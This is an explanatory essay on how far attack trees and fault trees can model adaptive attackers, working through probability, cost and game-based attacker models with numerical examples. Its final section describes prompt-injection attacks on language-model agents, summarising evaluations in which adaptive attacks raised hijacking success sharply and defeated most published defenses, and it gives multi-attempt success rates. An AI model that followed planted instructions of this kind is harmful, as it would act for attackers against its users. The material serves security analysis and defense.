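# Can attack trees and fault trees model adaptive attackers and learning-enabled autonomous systems?

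## What attack trees and fault trees say, and what they assume

Fault trees and attack trees are diagrams that break an unwanted outcome, called the top event, into the smaller events that cause it. AND and OR gates join these events, and the analyst keeps dividing them until they reach events simple enough to need no further breakdown, called leaves. In a fault tree, the top event is a system failure, such as a reactor's emergency spray not starting, and the leaves are mostly component failures and human errors. In an attack tree, the top event is an attacker's goal and the leaves are the attacker's steps. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use fault trees to find weak points in a design and estimate how likely it is to fail. Security analysts use attack trees to decide which defenses to pay for.

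Fault trees were developed for equipment that breaks, and attack trees for intruders who carry out a plan. Many systems now involve attackers who change course when a step fails, vision software that learned its behaviour from examples, or AI agents that choose their own actions. How well the two methods apply to these systems depends on their assumptions. Some assumptions are part of the tree itself, while others are needed only for the calculations.

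### Four kinds of tree

Boeing, which used fault trees on the Minuteman missile, credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the technique in 1962. Ericson (1999) attributes it to H. Watson of Bell Labs, with A. Mearns, in work for the Air Force on Minuteman's launch control system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) became the field's main reference. It defines "fault" more broadly than "failure". In one of its examples, a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because an attendant mistimed the command. No part has failed, but the event is a fault and can go into the tree. So a fault tree can, at least in principle, include a component that does harm while working as built.

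Weiss applied the idea to security in 1991 under the name threat logic trees. The first example broke down the goal of gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX machine. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty related methods, traces the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. Most people credit it to Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), the magazine article that made the method popular. In Schneier's example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or tampering with its installation beforehand. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening in and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud.

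Attack-defense trees include the defender's actions as well as the attacker's. In *Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), Kordy, Mauw and colleagues let any node carry a countermeasure, which can in turn carry a counterattack. In their example, a company hires a security guard to protect its building. The attacker may bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. The company can counter all three with video cameras. The paper describes such a scenario as a game between two players, but the tree only lists each side's moves and gives no rule for choosing among them as play goes on.

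An attack-fault tree has both accidents and attack steps among its leaves. In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) credit the form to a 2017 paper by Kumar and Stoelinga and use a version that also includes defenses. One of their cases is Gridshield, a mechanism that throttles electric-car chargers to keep a power grid from overloading. The Gridshield tree has no probabilities, but they still concluded from it that a large-scale attack is unlikely without an insider. An engineer can also query the tree to find which attacks succeed while a given defense is switched on.

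### From the diagram to a formula

For example, an attacker might have two ways to read a company's customer records. One is to steal a password. The other is to use an injection, a malicious query that the company's web form passes to its database, and also get the data out of the network. The top event is an OR gate whose inputs are the password leaf and an AND gate over two leaves, "injection succeeds" and "data gets out".

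The structure function is the Boolean formula behind such a drawing. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define it from the leaves upward. Start with a set of steps that the attacker completes. A leaf has the value 1 if it belongs to that set and 0 if not. An OR gate has the value 1 if at least one of its children does, and an AND gate only if all of them do. The value at the top tells whether the set of steps succeeds. Writing P for the password, I for the injection and E for getting the data out, the formula is

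f = P OR (I AND E).

*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) uses the same recursive function for fault trees. In their logic, attack trees and fault trees differ only in what their leaves represent.

Three leaves allow eight sets of steps, of which five succeed. Fault tree analysts call a set that brings about the top event a cut set, and a cut set is minimal if removing any one of its steps would prevent the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {P} and {I, E}. A set of steps succeeds exactly when it contains at least one of these, because in a tree of AND and OR gates an extra step never turns a success into a failure. Minimal cut sets are useful even without numerical estimates. For example, {P} has only one member, so one stolen password is enough, and filtering outbound traffic will not close that route, however much the company spends on it.

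In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, Mantel and Probst criticize formal definitions of this sort for leaving the link to the attacker's goal vague. The formula lists which combinations count as success, but it doesn't specify whether the goal must last or hold only for a moment, whether other people's actions may come in between, or how sure one must be that the attack caused the result. In practice the analyst decides these questions while drawing the gates, often without noticing.

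### Passing numbers up the tree

Now give each leaf a probability: 0.1 for the password, 0.3 for the injection, 0.5 for getting the data out. The bottom-up calculation starts from the leaves and works out each gate from its children. Both inputs of the AND gate must happen, so their probabilities multiply:

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The OR gate at the top stays off only if both routes fail, so

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.15) = 1 − 0.765 = 0.235.

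The attacker reads the records with probability 0.235. Adding up the five successful sets one by one gives the same figure.

That is the chance that at least one route works for an attacker who tries both. To calculate the probability that the single best attack succeeds, we instead take the larger of the OR gate's inputs, which gives 0.15. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues distinguish the two quantities because they have different mathematical properties. The two are easy to confuse when both are called "probability of attack".

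The same bottom-up calculation works for other quantities if the analyst changes the operations at the gates. For cost, an AND gate adds its children's costs and an OR gate takes the lowest. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is then the cheapest attack. Mauw and Oostdijk showed in 2005 that the calculation is sound for metrics such as cost when the operation at AND gates distributes over the one at OR gates, as addition does over taking a minimum. When that holds and the diagram is a proper tree, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the tree's size.

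### When one step serves two branches

The diagram is often a directed acyclic graph (DAG) rather than a proper tree, though most writers still call it a tree. Each arrow leads from a goal to something it depends on, and no path returns to its start, but a node can have more than one parent. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, a thief can pick a pocket by skill or by luck, and either way must first walk up beside the victim, so the leaf "walk next to victim" has two parents.

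Bottom-up calculation fails when branches share a step, because each gate combines its inputs as if they had no steps in common. Suppose the company encrypts its records, so that the attacker must both enter the database and obtain the decryption key. One administrator's password, which the attacker steals with probability 0.1, provides both. The AND gate multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 and gives 0.01, but the true probability is 0.1 because one theft is enough. An OR gate would instead overestimate the probability, giving 0.19 rather than 0.1. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show the same problem with costs, using three steps that cost 3, 2 and 4, where the step costing 2 satisfies both halves of an AND gate. Bottom-up calculation counts that step twice and gives a minimum cost of 4, although the attacker needs to spend only 2.

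Nodes with the same label do not always represent the same event, however. Kordy and colleagues, whose attack-defense trees allow no shared nodes, have two nodes labelled "Window" in their building example and note that these may or may not be the same physical window. They also imagine three doors that one key opens. One opening can represent all three when the analyst asks whether the attack is possible, but each door must be counted when the analyst asks how long it takes. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to treat nodes with the same label as one event or several before an algorithm can analyze the tree.

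A binary decision diagram avoids the double counting by checking the leaves in a fixed order, each at most once along any path. In the plain version of the customer-records case, the first check is whether the attacker has the password. If so (0.1), the attack has succeeded. If not (0.9), the injection must succeed and the data must get out, which adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. The total is again 0.235, and the method stays correct however many gates share the password, provided the leaf probabilities are accurate. Shared steps do make the calculation harder. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard once branches share steps, which means that no known method is fast on every large tree. They add that the decision diagrams usually stay small in practice.

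### Four assumptions

The calculation that gave 0.235 rests on four assumptions:

1. An attack is a set of steps fixed in advance.
2. Each leaf has one stable number.
3. Leaves are yes/no events and independent of one another.
4. The list of leaves is complete.

Attack trees and fault trees fix their steps in advance. The structure function takes a set of completed steps and returns whether the top event occurs. It cannot represent a plan such as "try the injection, and if an alarm goes off, telephone the help desk instead". An analyst can draw both the injection and the telephone call under an OR gate, but this loses the condition. Extensions that add order do not restore it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* already had a priority AND gate, whose inputs must occur in a given sequence, and attack trees have a sequential AND. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) points out that order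 was implicit in attack trees from the start. For example, in one of Schneier's own trees the attacker has to get access to a hard drive before reading a file on it. These gates make an attack a sequence of steps instead of a set, but someone could still write down the whole sequence before the first move.

Only the probability calculation requires stable numbers. The customer-records tree would keep its formula and both minimal cut sets if every probability were deleted. Some definitions attach a failure probability to each leaf as part of the tree, but the structure function does not use it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) likewise treats the failure models of the leaves as separate from the architecture of the tree. Schneier expected the values to change as attacks got easier, and advised recalculating. That works if the analyst recalculates at the right moment, but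 averaging the leaf probabilities before combining them can give the wrong result, as *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) warns. Suppose two leaves under an AND gate both have probability 0.1 for half the year and 0.5 for the other half. Each leaf averages 0.3, and multiplying these averages gives 0.09, but the average for the gate is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13. Passing whole functions of time up the tree instead of single numbers avoids this error, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this is possible. A leaf whose probability depends on what the attacker learned last time is harder to handle, because its value depends on the history of the attack and not only on the date.

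Yes/no events and independence are separate assumptions. The yes/no assumption is part of the notation. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the 1981 handbook, calls the binary outcome "intrinsic" to a fault tree. The 1981 handbook notes that a valve that opens partially is difficult to model this way. An analyst can set a threshold and count everything beyond it as a fault, which is often good enough for a valve.

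*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* calls independence an intrinsic feature of fault trees, whereas the survey by Kordy and colleagues counts it among the extra assumptions needed for probabilities. The survey seems right. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) describes a fault tree as a Boolean function and a separate probability distribution over the outcomes of the leaves, and the function is the same whatever the distribution. Suppose an attacker skilled enough to manage the injection gets the data out nine times in ten. The AND gate's probability is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the top event's rises from 0.235 to 0.343, but the tree's structure does not change. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives a notation for this, labelling the second input "B given the occurrence of A". Fault trees therefore handle a dependence well when the analyst knows about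 it and can quantify it.

The notation also does not ensure that a tree is complete. The 1981 and 2002 handbooks both state that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only what the analyst judged credible or realistic. Yet Stamatelatos and colleagues also write that a fault tree can be converted into a success tree, whose conditions, if assured, guarantee that the top event will not occur. Both statements can be true only if the guarantee is limited to the events in the tree. Similarly, 0.235 is the chance that someone reads the records by one of two routes, and taking it as the chance that someone reads them at all assumes that there are no other routes. If there is a third route with a probability of 0.2, independent of the others, the real figure is 1 − 0.765 × 0.8 = 0.388. A missing alternative always makes the calculated probability too low, and no calculation on the tree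 will reveal the omission. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else, letting them add whatever they think of, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

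## Attackers who choose each step after seeing the last result

An adaptive attacker chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier steps, so the tree's assumption of a fixed set of steps no longer holds. Such an attacker follows a strategy, a rule that gives the next move for every possible history of results. Researchers who study adaptive attackers still use the same tree diagram, but add a separate model of how the attacker may work through it. The choice of that model can change whether a system is judged secure.

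Suppose the contents of a company's archive are worth 700 to an attacker. To get in, the attacker must both copy a keycard, which costs 100 to attempt and succeeds with probability 0.5, and coax a door code out of an employee, which costs 60 to attempt and succeeds with probability 0.2. The tree is a single AND gate over two leaves. Its formula and numbers stay the same in all five models below.

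### Five attackers on one tree

*Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (Lenin, 2015) compares these models and adds another. All of them assume a rational attacker, who attacks only if the expected profit is positive and then chooses the most profitable attack. An organisation counts as secure if no attack on it would be profitable.

In the parallel model, the attacker picks a set of steps and launches them all at once, with one try at each. The expected profit is the probability of success times the prize, minus the expenses of every step in the set. Expenses include the penalties an attacker can expect to pay if caught, which the archive example leaves out. Here the profit is

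0.5 × 0.2 × 700 − (100 + 60) = 70 − 160 = −90.

An attacker can profit from launching more steps than the goal requires, since a spare route raises the chance of success. The calculation must therefore consider redundant sets of steps as well as minimal ones, and the work grows exponentially in the worst case. Lenin reports a practical limit of about 30 leaves for exact results. A genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of steps and repeatedly recombines the best ones, can handle more than 100. But its result can fall below the attacker's true maximum profit, never above it, so it can make a profitable target look safe.

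Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, let the attacker choose the order of the steps. The order is still fixed in advance, but the attacker skips any step that can no longer affect the outcome. In the customer-records tree of the previous section, a stolen password makes the injection pointless, and a failed injection makes it pointless to try getting the data out. In the archive example, the attacker does better to try the code first. The attacker spends 60 on the code and, one time in five, another 100 on the keycard, so the expected expenses are 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 80. The chance of success is still 0.1, so the expected profit is 70 − 80 = −10, compared with −60 when starting with the keycard.

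Jürgenson and Willemson prove that this holds in general. For a given set of steps, the order does not affect the chance of success, and skipping steps can only lower the expenses. The serial attacker therefore does at least as well as the parallel one, and strictly better if every step costs something. For a given order on a proper tree, the number of operations their algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of leaves. But there are many possible orders, more than 3.6 million for ten steps. Niitsoo (2010), in *Optimal Adversary Behavior for the Serial Model of Financial Attack Trees*, found a way to compute the best expected gain in linear time, provided that the attacker considers the attacks in what he calls a goal-oriented way.

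In the fully adaptive model, the attacker has no fixed order and picks the next step, or gives up, after each result. Jürgenson and Willemson still thought this case too complicated to analyse. The exact calculation is easy to state, though. Leaving out the risk of getting caught, the value of any position is the largest of 0, for giving up, and the following quantity for each step still available:

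−cost + p × (value after success) + (1 − p) × (value after failure).

If the attacker already has the code, trying for the keycard is worth 0.5 × 700 − 100 = 250. At the start, trying for the code is worth −60 + 0.2 × 250 = −10, and trying for the keycard is worth −60. Giving up is worth 0, so the attacker does not attack. With only two steps and an AND gate, an adaptive attacker does no better than one following a good fixed order, because any failure ends the attack. Adaptive attackers can do better in larger trees, but each step may be untried, done or failed, so 20 steps allow up to 3.5 billion positions. Lenin considers the exact method hardly usable in practice. He also points out that the attacker gets only one try at each step and that the game ends if the attacker is caught, which may not be true of a real attacker.

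The infinite repetition model lets the attacker retry a failed step any number of times. The attacker reaches the nth attempt only if the previous n − 1 have failed, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. So the expected expense of a step with cost C is

C × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = C / p,

and the step is certain to succeed eventually. The keycard now costs 100 / 0.5 = 200 and the code 60 / 0.2 = 300. The expected profit is 700 − 500 = +200, and the archive, which was not worth attacking in any of the earlier models, has become a target.

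The failure-free model starts from this result. It assumes that every step succeeds at the first attempt and costs C / p, so the tree no longer contains probabilities. If there is no risk of getting caught, the model gives the same answers as infinite repetition. Lenin's own version also lets the attacker carry on after being caught.

| Model | What the attacker may do | Expected profit | Prize at which the attack breaks even | Finding the best attack |
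|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | launch a set of steps at once | −90 | 1,600 | exponential in the worst case |
| Serial | fix an order, skip and stop | −10 | 800 | fast for one order, but there are many orders |
| Fully adaptive | choose after each result, or give up | 0 (no attack) | 800 | exact method impractical |
| Infinite repetition | also retry failed steps | +200 | 500 | equivalent to failure-free |
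| Failure-free | succeed at once, at price C / p | +200 | 500 | NP-complete in Lenin's version, linear on proper trees |

The reversal does not depend on unlimited retries, because a single retry is enough to make the attack profitable. Suppose the attacker tries for the code once and, if that works, can try for the keycard up to twice instead of once. The chance of getting the keycard is then 0.75 and the average cost of trying is 150, so having the code is worth 0.75 × 700 − 150 = 375, and the whole attack is worth −60 + 0.2 × 375 = +15. With up to three attempts at each step the profit is about 67, and the 200 is the limit as the number of attempts grows.

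### Why an unrealistic attacker is easier to analyse

The computation gets harder from the parallel model to the fully adaptive one, but it becomes easier again when the attacker can retry without limit. Lenin explains that a failed attempt then leaves the attacker in the same position as before. The money spent is lost whatever the attacker does next, so the step that was best before is still the best. The attacker's strategy therefore reduces to a list of steps, each repeated until it works.

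Finding the best list is the minimum-cost attack problem from the previous section, with C / p at each leaf instead of C. On a proper tree, one bottom-up pass solves it. Lenin proves that deciding whether an attack is profitable is NP-complete if branches share steps. That is still hard on large trees, but solving step-by-step games in general tends to belong to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than anything in NP.

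The exaggerated attacker also gives the defender a one-sided guarantee. A method that estimates the attacker's exact profit can err in either direction, and an underestimate could lead the defender to believe that a vulnerable organisation is secure. Lenin therefore wants an upper bound on the profit. If an attacker with unlimited time and money cannot profit from the steps in the tree, no real attacker can either. Finding that the unlimited attacker can profit proves much less, because a real attacker may lack the patience or the budget to do the same.

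He handles shared steps similarly, dividing the cost of a step by the number of times it occurs. In the earlier example, where bottom-up calculation counted a step costing 2 twice, entering it as 1 in each place gives the correct total of 2. In other trees the method underestimates the attack's cost, which errs on the side of caution.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker is cleverer or more persistent than the analyst imagined, but not if the analyst's numbers are wrong. If the analyst believes the code works with probability 0.1 when the true probability is 0.2, the calculated expense is 600 instead of 300, and the calculated profit is −100 instead of +200. A missing leaf causes the same kind of error. The formula C / p also requires every attempt to have the same cost and chance of success as the first, so it does not fit attackers whose success rates and costs change with experience.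 It also treats each failure as bad luck. If the code attempt failed because the company has abolished door codes, the hundredth attempt will fail too. The formula then understates what the attack costs, so the bound remains safe but becomes loose.

A loose bound makes the defender spend more than necessary, which Lenin calls over-securing. To make the archive unattractive in the failure-free model, the company must raise the attacker's expenses from 500 to 700, for instance by cutting the code's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.12. In the serial model it need not spend anything. The extra spending is reasonable here, since one retry makes the attack profitable. But if the prize were 510, the failure-free model would still show a profit of 10, while a real attacker would need to be ready for five attempts at the keycard to gain anything, and would then gain almost nothing. Lenin advises exaggerating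 the attacker's abilities only as much as is needed for the calculation to finish in reasonable time. He also offers a variant with a limited budget, for use when the defender reliably knows the attacker's means.

### Turning the diagram into a decision process

The attacker in the archive waits for the results of their own steps, but an attacker can also wait for accidents. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives an example with two components, where disabling either one shuts the system down. Disabling a component requires both an accidental failure, which has probability 0.5, and an attack that costs 10.

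If the attacker has to commit before seeing any failures, attacking one component costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Attacking both costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.75, the chance that at least one has failed. An attacker who can see which components have failed attacks one of those, or does nothing if neither has failed. This also succeeds with probability 0.75, but it costs at most 10 and 7.5 on average. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg keeps both the maximum and the average cost because the maximum matters to an attacker with a fixed budget and one target, while the average matters to one who attacks many similar systems.

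The two attackers face the same attack-fault tree but differ in which failures they know about when deciding on each attack step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg adds this information to the tree. A strategy then gives a decision for every pattern of failures that the attacker might see. Even this small tree has 256 strategies, because the attacker chooses one of four possible attacks for each of four failure patterns (4⁴).

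He turns the tree into a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, instead of listing them. He first orders the leaves to respect time, so that every failure the attacker can see comes before the decisions that depend on it. Then he builds a binary decision diagram that checks the leaves in that order. Each point in the diagram becomes a state. If the leaf is an accidental failure, the exit is random. If the leaf is an attack step, the attacker picks the exit, and the exit for "attack" carries the cost of the step. The two end points of the diagram are success and failure for the attacker.

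The calculation works backwards from the end points. Each state gets a list of the achievable pairs of success probability and cost, leaving out any pair if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. In the example, if the first component has not failed, the second fails half the time, and attacking it then costs 10, so this state has a success probability of 0.5 at a maximum cost of 10. If the first component has failed, the attacker can succeed for certain at a cost of 10. The state before these two leads to each with probability 0.5, so its success probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 at a maximum cost of 10. The calculation also gives the best strategy.

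Attack steps in this model always succeed once the attacker has paid for them. An uncertain step can still be represented as an AND gate over a certain step and a chance event that the attacker sees only afterwards. The archive can be modelled this way. The best course that starts with the code is worth −10 if the attacker learns whether the code worked before deciding on the keycard, whereas trying both steps without learning this first is worth −90.

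Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also applied the method to a published attack-fault tree for an oil pipeline, measuring the attacker's cost in expected attack time. There are 2³¹ possible strategies, about two billion, but the decision diagram has only 66 nodes, and only four combinations of probability and maximum cost are worth considering. With no attack, the pipeline leaks with probability 0.0021. A maximum cost of 541 raises this to 0.0538, and a maximum cost of 546 makes the leak certain. An analyst who looked only for the lowest-cost attack with a noticeable effect would miss that a slightly higher cost guarantees a leak. These figures depend on simplifications, such as replacing failure rates over time with fixed probabilities for one year.

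A path through the decision diagram visits each leaf at most once and never returns to an earlier state. Modeling a retry would require an arrow from a state back to itself, which Markov decision processes allow but this translation does not produce.

### When the defender reacts as well

In an attack-defense tree, both sides can adapt. Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, use the example of an attacker who tries to infect a computer with a virus. The attacker first gets the virus file onto the machine by e-mail or USB stick. The defender may run an anti-virus program. The attacker then executes the file, and the defender may restore the system registry to an earlier state. Sequential gates split the tree into three phases, and each side can base its actions in one phase on what happened in earlier phases.

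They write a strategy as a decision tree, a separate diagram that belongs to one player. Some of its nodes are actions and others are questions about earlier phases. One attacker strategy is to send the e-mail, wait, and execute the file only if the e-mail got through and the anti-virus program did not stop it. A defender strategy is to run the anti-virus program only if the e-mail got through, and to restore the registry only if the program then failed. With these two strategies, the attack succeeds if the e-mail works (0.2), the anti-virus program fails (0.3), restoring the registry fails (0.15) and the file runs (0.75):

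0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.00675.

Waiting does not change this probability, but it saves the attacker money. The e-mail costs 20 and executing the file costs 50, so an attacker who commits to both pays 70. An attacker who waits executes the file only 6% of the time and so pays 20 + 0.06 × 50 = 23 on average.

To search all strategies instead of comparing one pair, Aslanyan and colleagues translate the tree into a stochastic game, in which two players' choices and chance determine the next state. Each phase becomes a small game in which the defender picks a set of actions, the attacker sees them and picks a set in reply, and chance decides whether the phase succeeds. The researchers then attach a copy of the next phase's game to each possible ending of the previous one. The program PRISM-games can find, for example, the highest probability of success that the attacker can guarantee whatever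 the defender does. It also returns a strategy that achieves this probability, which the researchers convert back into a decision tree. If neither side cares about cost, the attacker in the virus example uses both the e-mail and the USB stick, the defender uses both defenses, and the attack succeeds with probability about 0.023.

The attacker sees the defender's current actions, but the defender does not see the attacker's. Aslanyan and colleagues chose this so that any error would overstate the danger. Lenin reasons the same way. The extra information requires more computation, since a phase with ten actions on each side has more than a million combinations of choices.

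The players adapt only between phases. Within a phase, each side commits to a set of actions, as in the parallel model, so players cannot adapt in a tree without sequential gates. They can adapt only where the analyst has drawn an order into the tree, and the notation allows sequential gates only above the ordinary AND and OR gates.

Eisentraut and Křetínský (2019) go further in *Expected Cost Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*. They argue that, unlike the classical calculation, a proper analysis of cost and success probability requires sequential decision making and non-tree structures. In the archive example, the expected expense of the whole attack is 80 if the attacker waits and 160 otherwise. The 80 depends on how often the attacker goes on to try the keycard, which no number at the keycard leaf can express because it depends on another leaf. They also allow the success of one event to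 trigger another elsewhere in the tree, and one step of their analysis turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph. Their games encode past costs in the states, because an attacker with a spending limit has to track the money already spent. They solve these games with PRISM-games, with an algorithm of their own, and in some settings by analysing the tree directly. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents software for constructing and analysing attack-defense trees and connecting them to verification tools.

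### Why solving one branch at a time can miss the best strategy

Bottom-up calculation solves each branch separately. It fails when branches share steps, and for adaptive attackers it can fail even when no steps are shared. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022) describes a thief who wants to enter a building unseen. The building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. The goal is an OR gate over "cross the first door unseen" and "cross the second door unseen".

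The thief can be sure of getting in by waiting until the guard picks a door and then using the other one. But the thief has no strategy that guarantees either particular leaf, because the guard can go to that door and stay there. Evaluating the leaves separately and combining the results at the OR gate therefore gives the wrong answer, so Brihaye and colleagues define strategies for the tree as a whole. In their setting, deciding whether some course of events lets the attacker succeed is NP-complete, while deciding whether the attacker can force success against an opponent is PSPACE-complete.

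The same thing can happen without an opponent who moves, as the guard does. The evidence comes from a related problem, in which someone pays to test the leaves one by one and wants to find out, for the lowest average cost, whether the top event is true. A depth-first tester works out whether each branch is true before moving to another, but on some AND-OR trees no depth-first order has the lowest average cost.

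The customer-records tree becomes such a case if we give the intruder two ways of getting the data out and change the numbers. The top event is still "password, or injection and data gets out", but now the data can leave by an ordinary outbound connection or by a hidden channel. The costs and chances are:

| Leaf | Cost of testing | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Password can be stolen | 100 | 0.9 |
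| Injection works | 10 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary connection is open | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hidden channel works | 1,000 | 0.5 |

A depth-first tester can sensibly test the two branches in either order. Testing the password first costs 100, and one time in ten the tester must also settle the injection branch, which costs at least 100.9 on average, so the total is about 110. Settling the injection branch first and testing the password only if that branch fails costs about 115. The injection branch is expensive because the tester must go on to the hidden channel if the connection is closed.

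A tester who is free to jump between branches starts with the ordinary connection, for 1. If it is open, the injection comes next and the password is the fallback, at an average cost of 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. If the connection is closed, the tester leaves that branch unfinished and turns to the password, returning to the injection and the hidden channel only if the password fails. That costs 100 + 0.1 × 910 = 191. The total is

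1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 191 = 38.1,

about a third of the best depth-first cost. The cheap test is valuable because its result tells the tester which branch to pursue. A calculation that reduces the injection branch to one cost and one probability before comparing it with the password has already thrown this information away. Most of the saving survives even with a fixed order, as long as the order may cross between branches: connection, injection, password, hidden channel, with pointless tests skipped, costs 39.0.

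These results concern the cost of evaluating a tree, not the attacker's profit, because a tester has to continue until the answer is known, while an attacker can give up and earns the prize only by succeeding. The two problems coincide if the prize is large enough that giving up is never worthwhile. With these numbers and one try at each step, that happens when the prize is above about 2,022. The attacker who probes the connection first then earns about 72 more than any depth-first attacker, with the same chance of success. For smaller prizes, the option of giving up changes the best strategy, and the analyst has to solve the fully adaptive problem.

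This difficulty doesn't arise in Lenin's version of the failure-free model. The attacker repeats each chosen step until it works, so no result gives them a reason to switch branches. The order of the steps makes no difference, and the branch-by-branch calculation is exact on a proper tree.

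## Attackers who learn from one attempt to the next

The adaptive attackers in the previous section choose well among steps with fixed costs and success rates. A learning attacker's attempts change those values. A step's success rate can rise with repeated attempts, and the cost of an attempt can fall as the attacker reuses tools and experience, or rise as the defender notices. The attacker can also find a method that the analyst did not include, so the tree has no leaf to update.

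The best recent measurements come from attacks on language-model agents, in which a language model decides which software tools to call to carry out a task. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in an e-mail, file or web page it reads. Testers can repeat such attacks thousands of times, which would be impractical with burglaries. Suppose the company in the customer-records tree now has an agent that reads its e-mail and can query the database. The injection leaf then stands for a successful prompt injection, and the analyst has to give it a probability.

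### One leaf before and after the attacker adapts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives two very different values for such a leaf. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles e-mail, travel, chat messages and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data. The agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time against the same model. Changing the injection leaf from 0.11 to 0.81 raises the probability of the top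 event from 0.15 to 0.46.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden answers). Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used methods that improve with feedback, including an algorithm that keeps rewriting its best attempts and a model trained by trial and error to write attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defenses, and from 2% to 96% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The attackers had ample computing power because the researchers wanted to find out whether each defense could fail, not how much work that would take.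 The figures therefore describe a determined attacker, and a leaf for a casual attacker should have a lower probability of success.

A low initial success rate was a poor guide to the final one. A standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search algorithm succeeded in 75% of the test cases, and half of those successes took 58 queries or fewer. An analyst who had entered 0 at the leaf would have ruled out the whole branch, since no number of attempts raises a probability of 0. A test of this size also cannot distinguish 0 from a rate of one or two percent.

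The trained attacker improved gradually against some defenses, but against one it got nowhere at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. The search algorithm usually gained little after 100 to 200 queries, although it was allowed 800. Success also depends on who is attacking. In 29 scenarios that both people and the algorithm tried, the algorithm succeeded in 69%, the best person to attempt all of them in 75%, and the participants as a group in every one. A leaf that represents a single attacker therefore needs a different success probability from one that represents anyone on the internet.

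### What 1, 10 and 100 attempts do to a leaf

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 1% then gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

after 100 attempts. Several tests now publish success rates for more than one attempt, so this formula can be checked.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rows for GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a later Gray Swan benchmark, so readers can compare those three models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the rates for GPT 5.6 Sol, and TechFeed has the one-attempt and 15-attempt rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last row is from CAISI's 2025 tests, in which staff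 tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times. The Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rows come from tests with other attacks and are not comparable with the rest.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
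| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |

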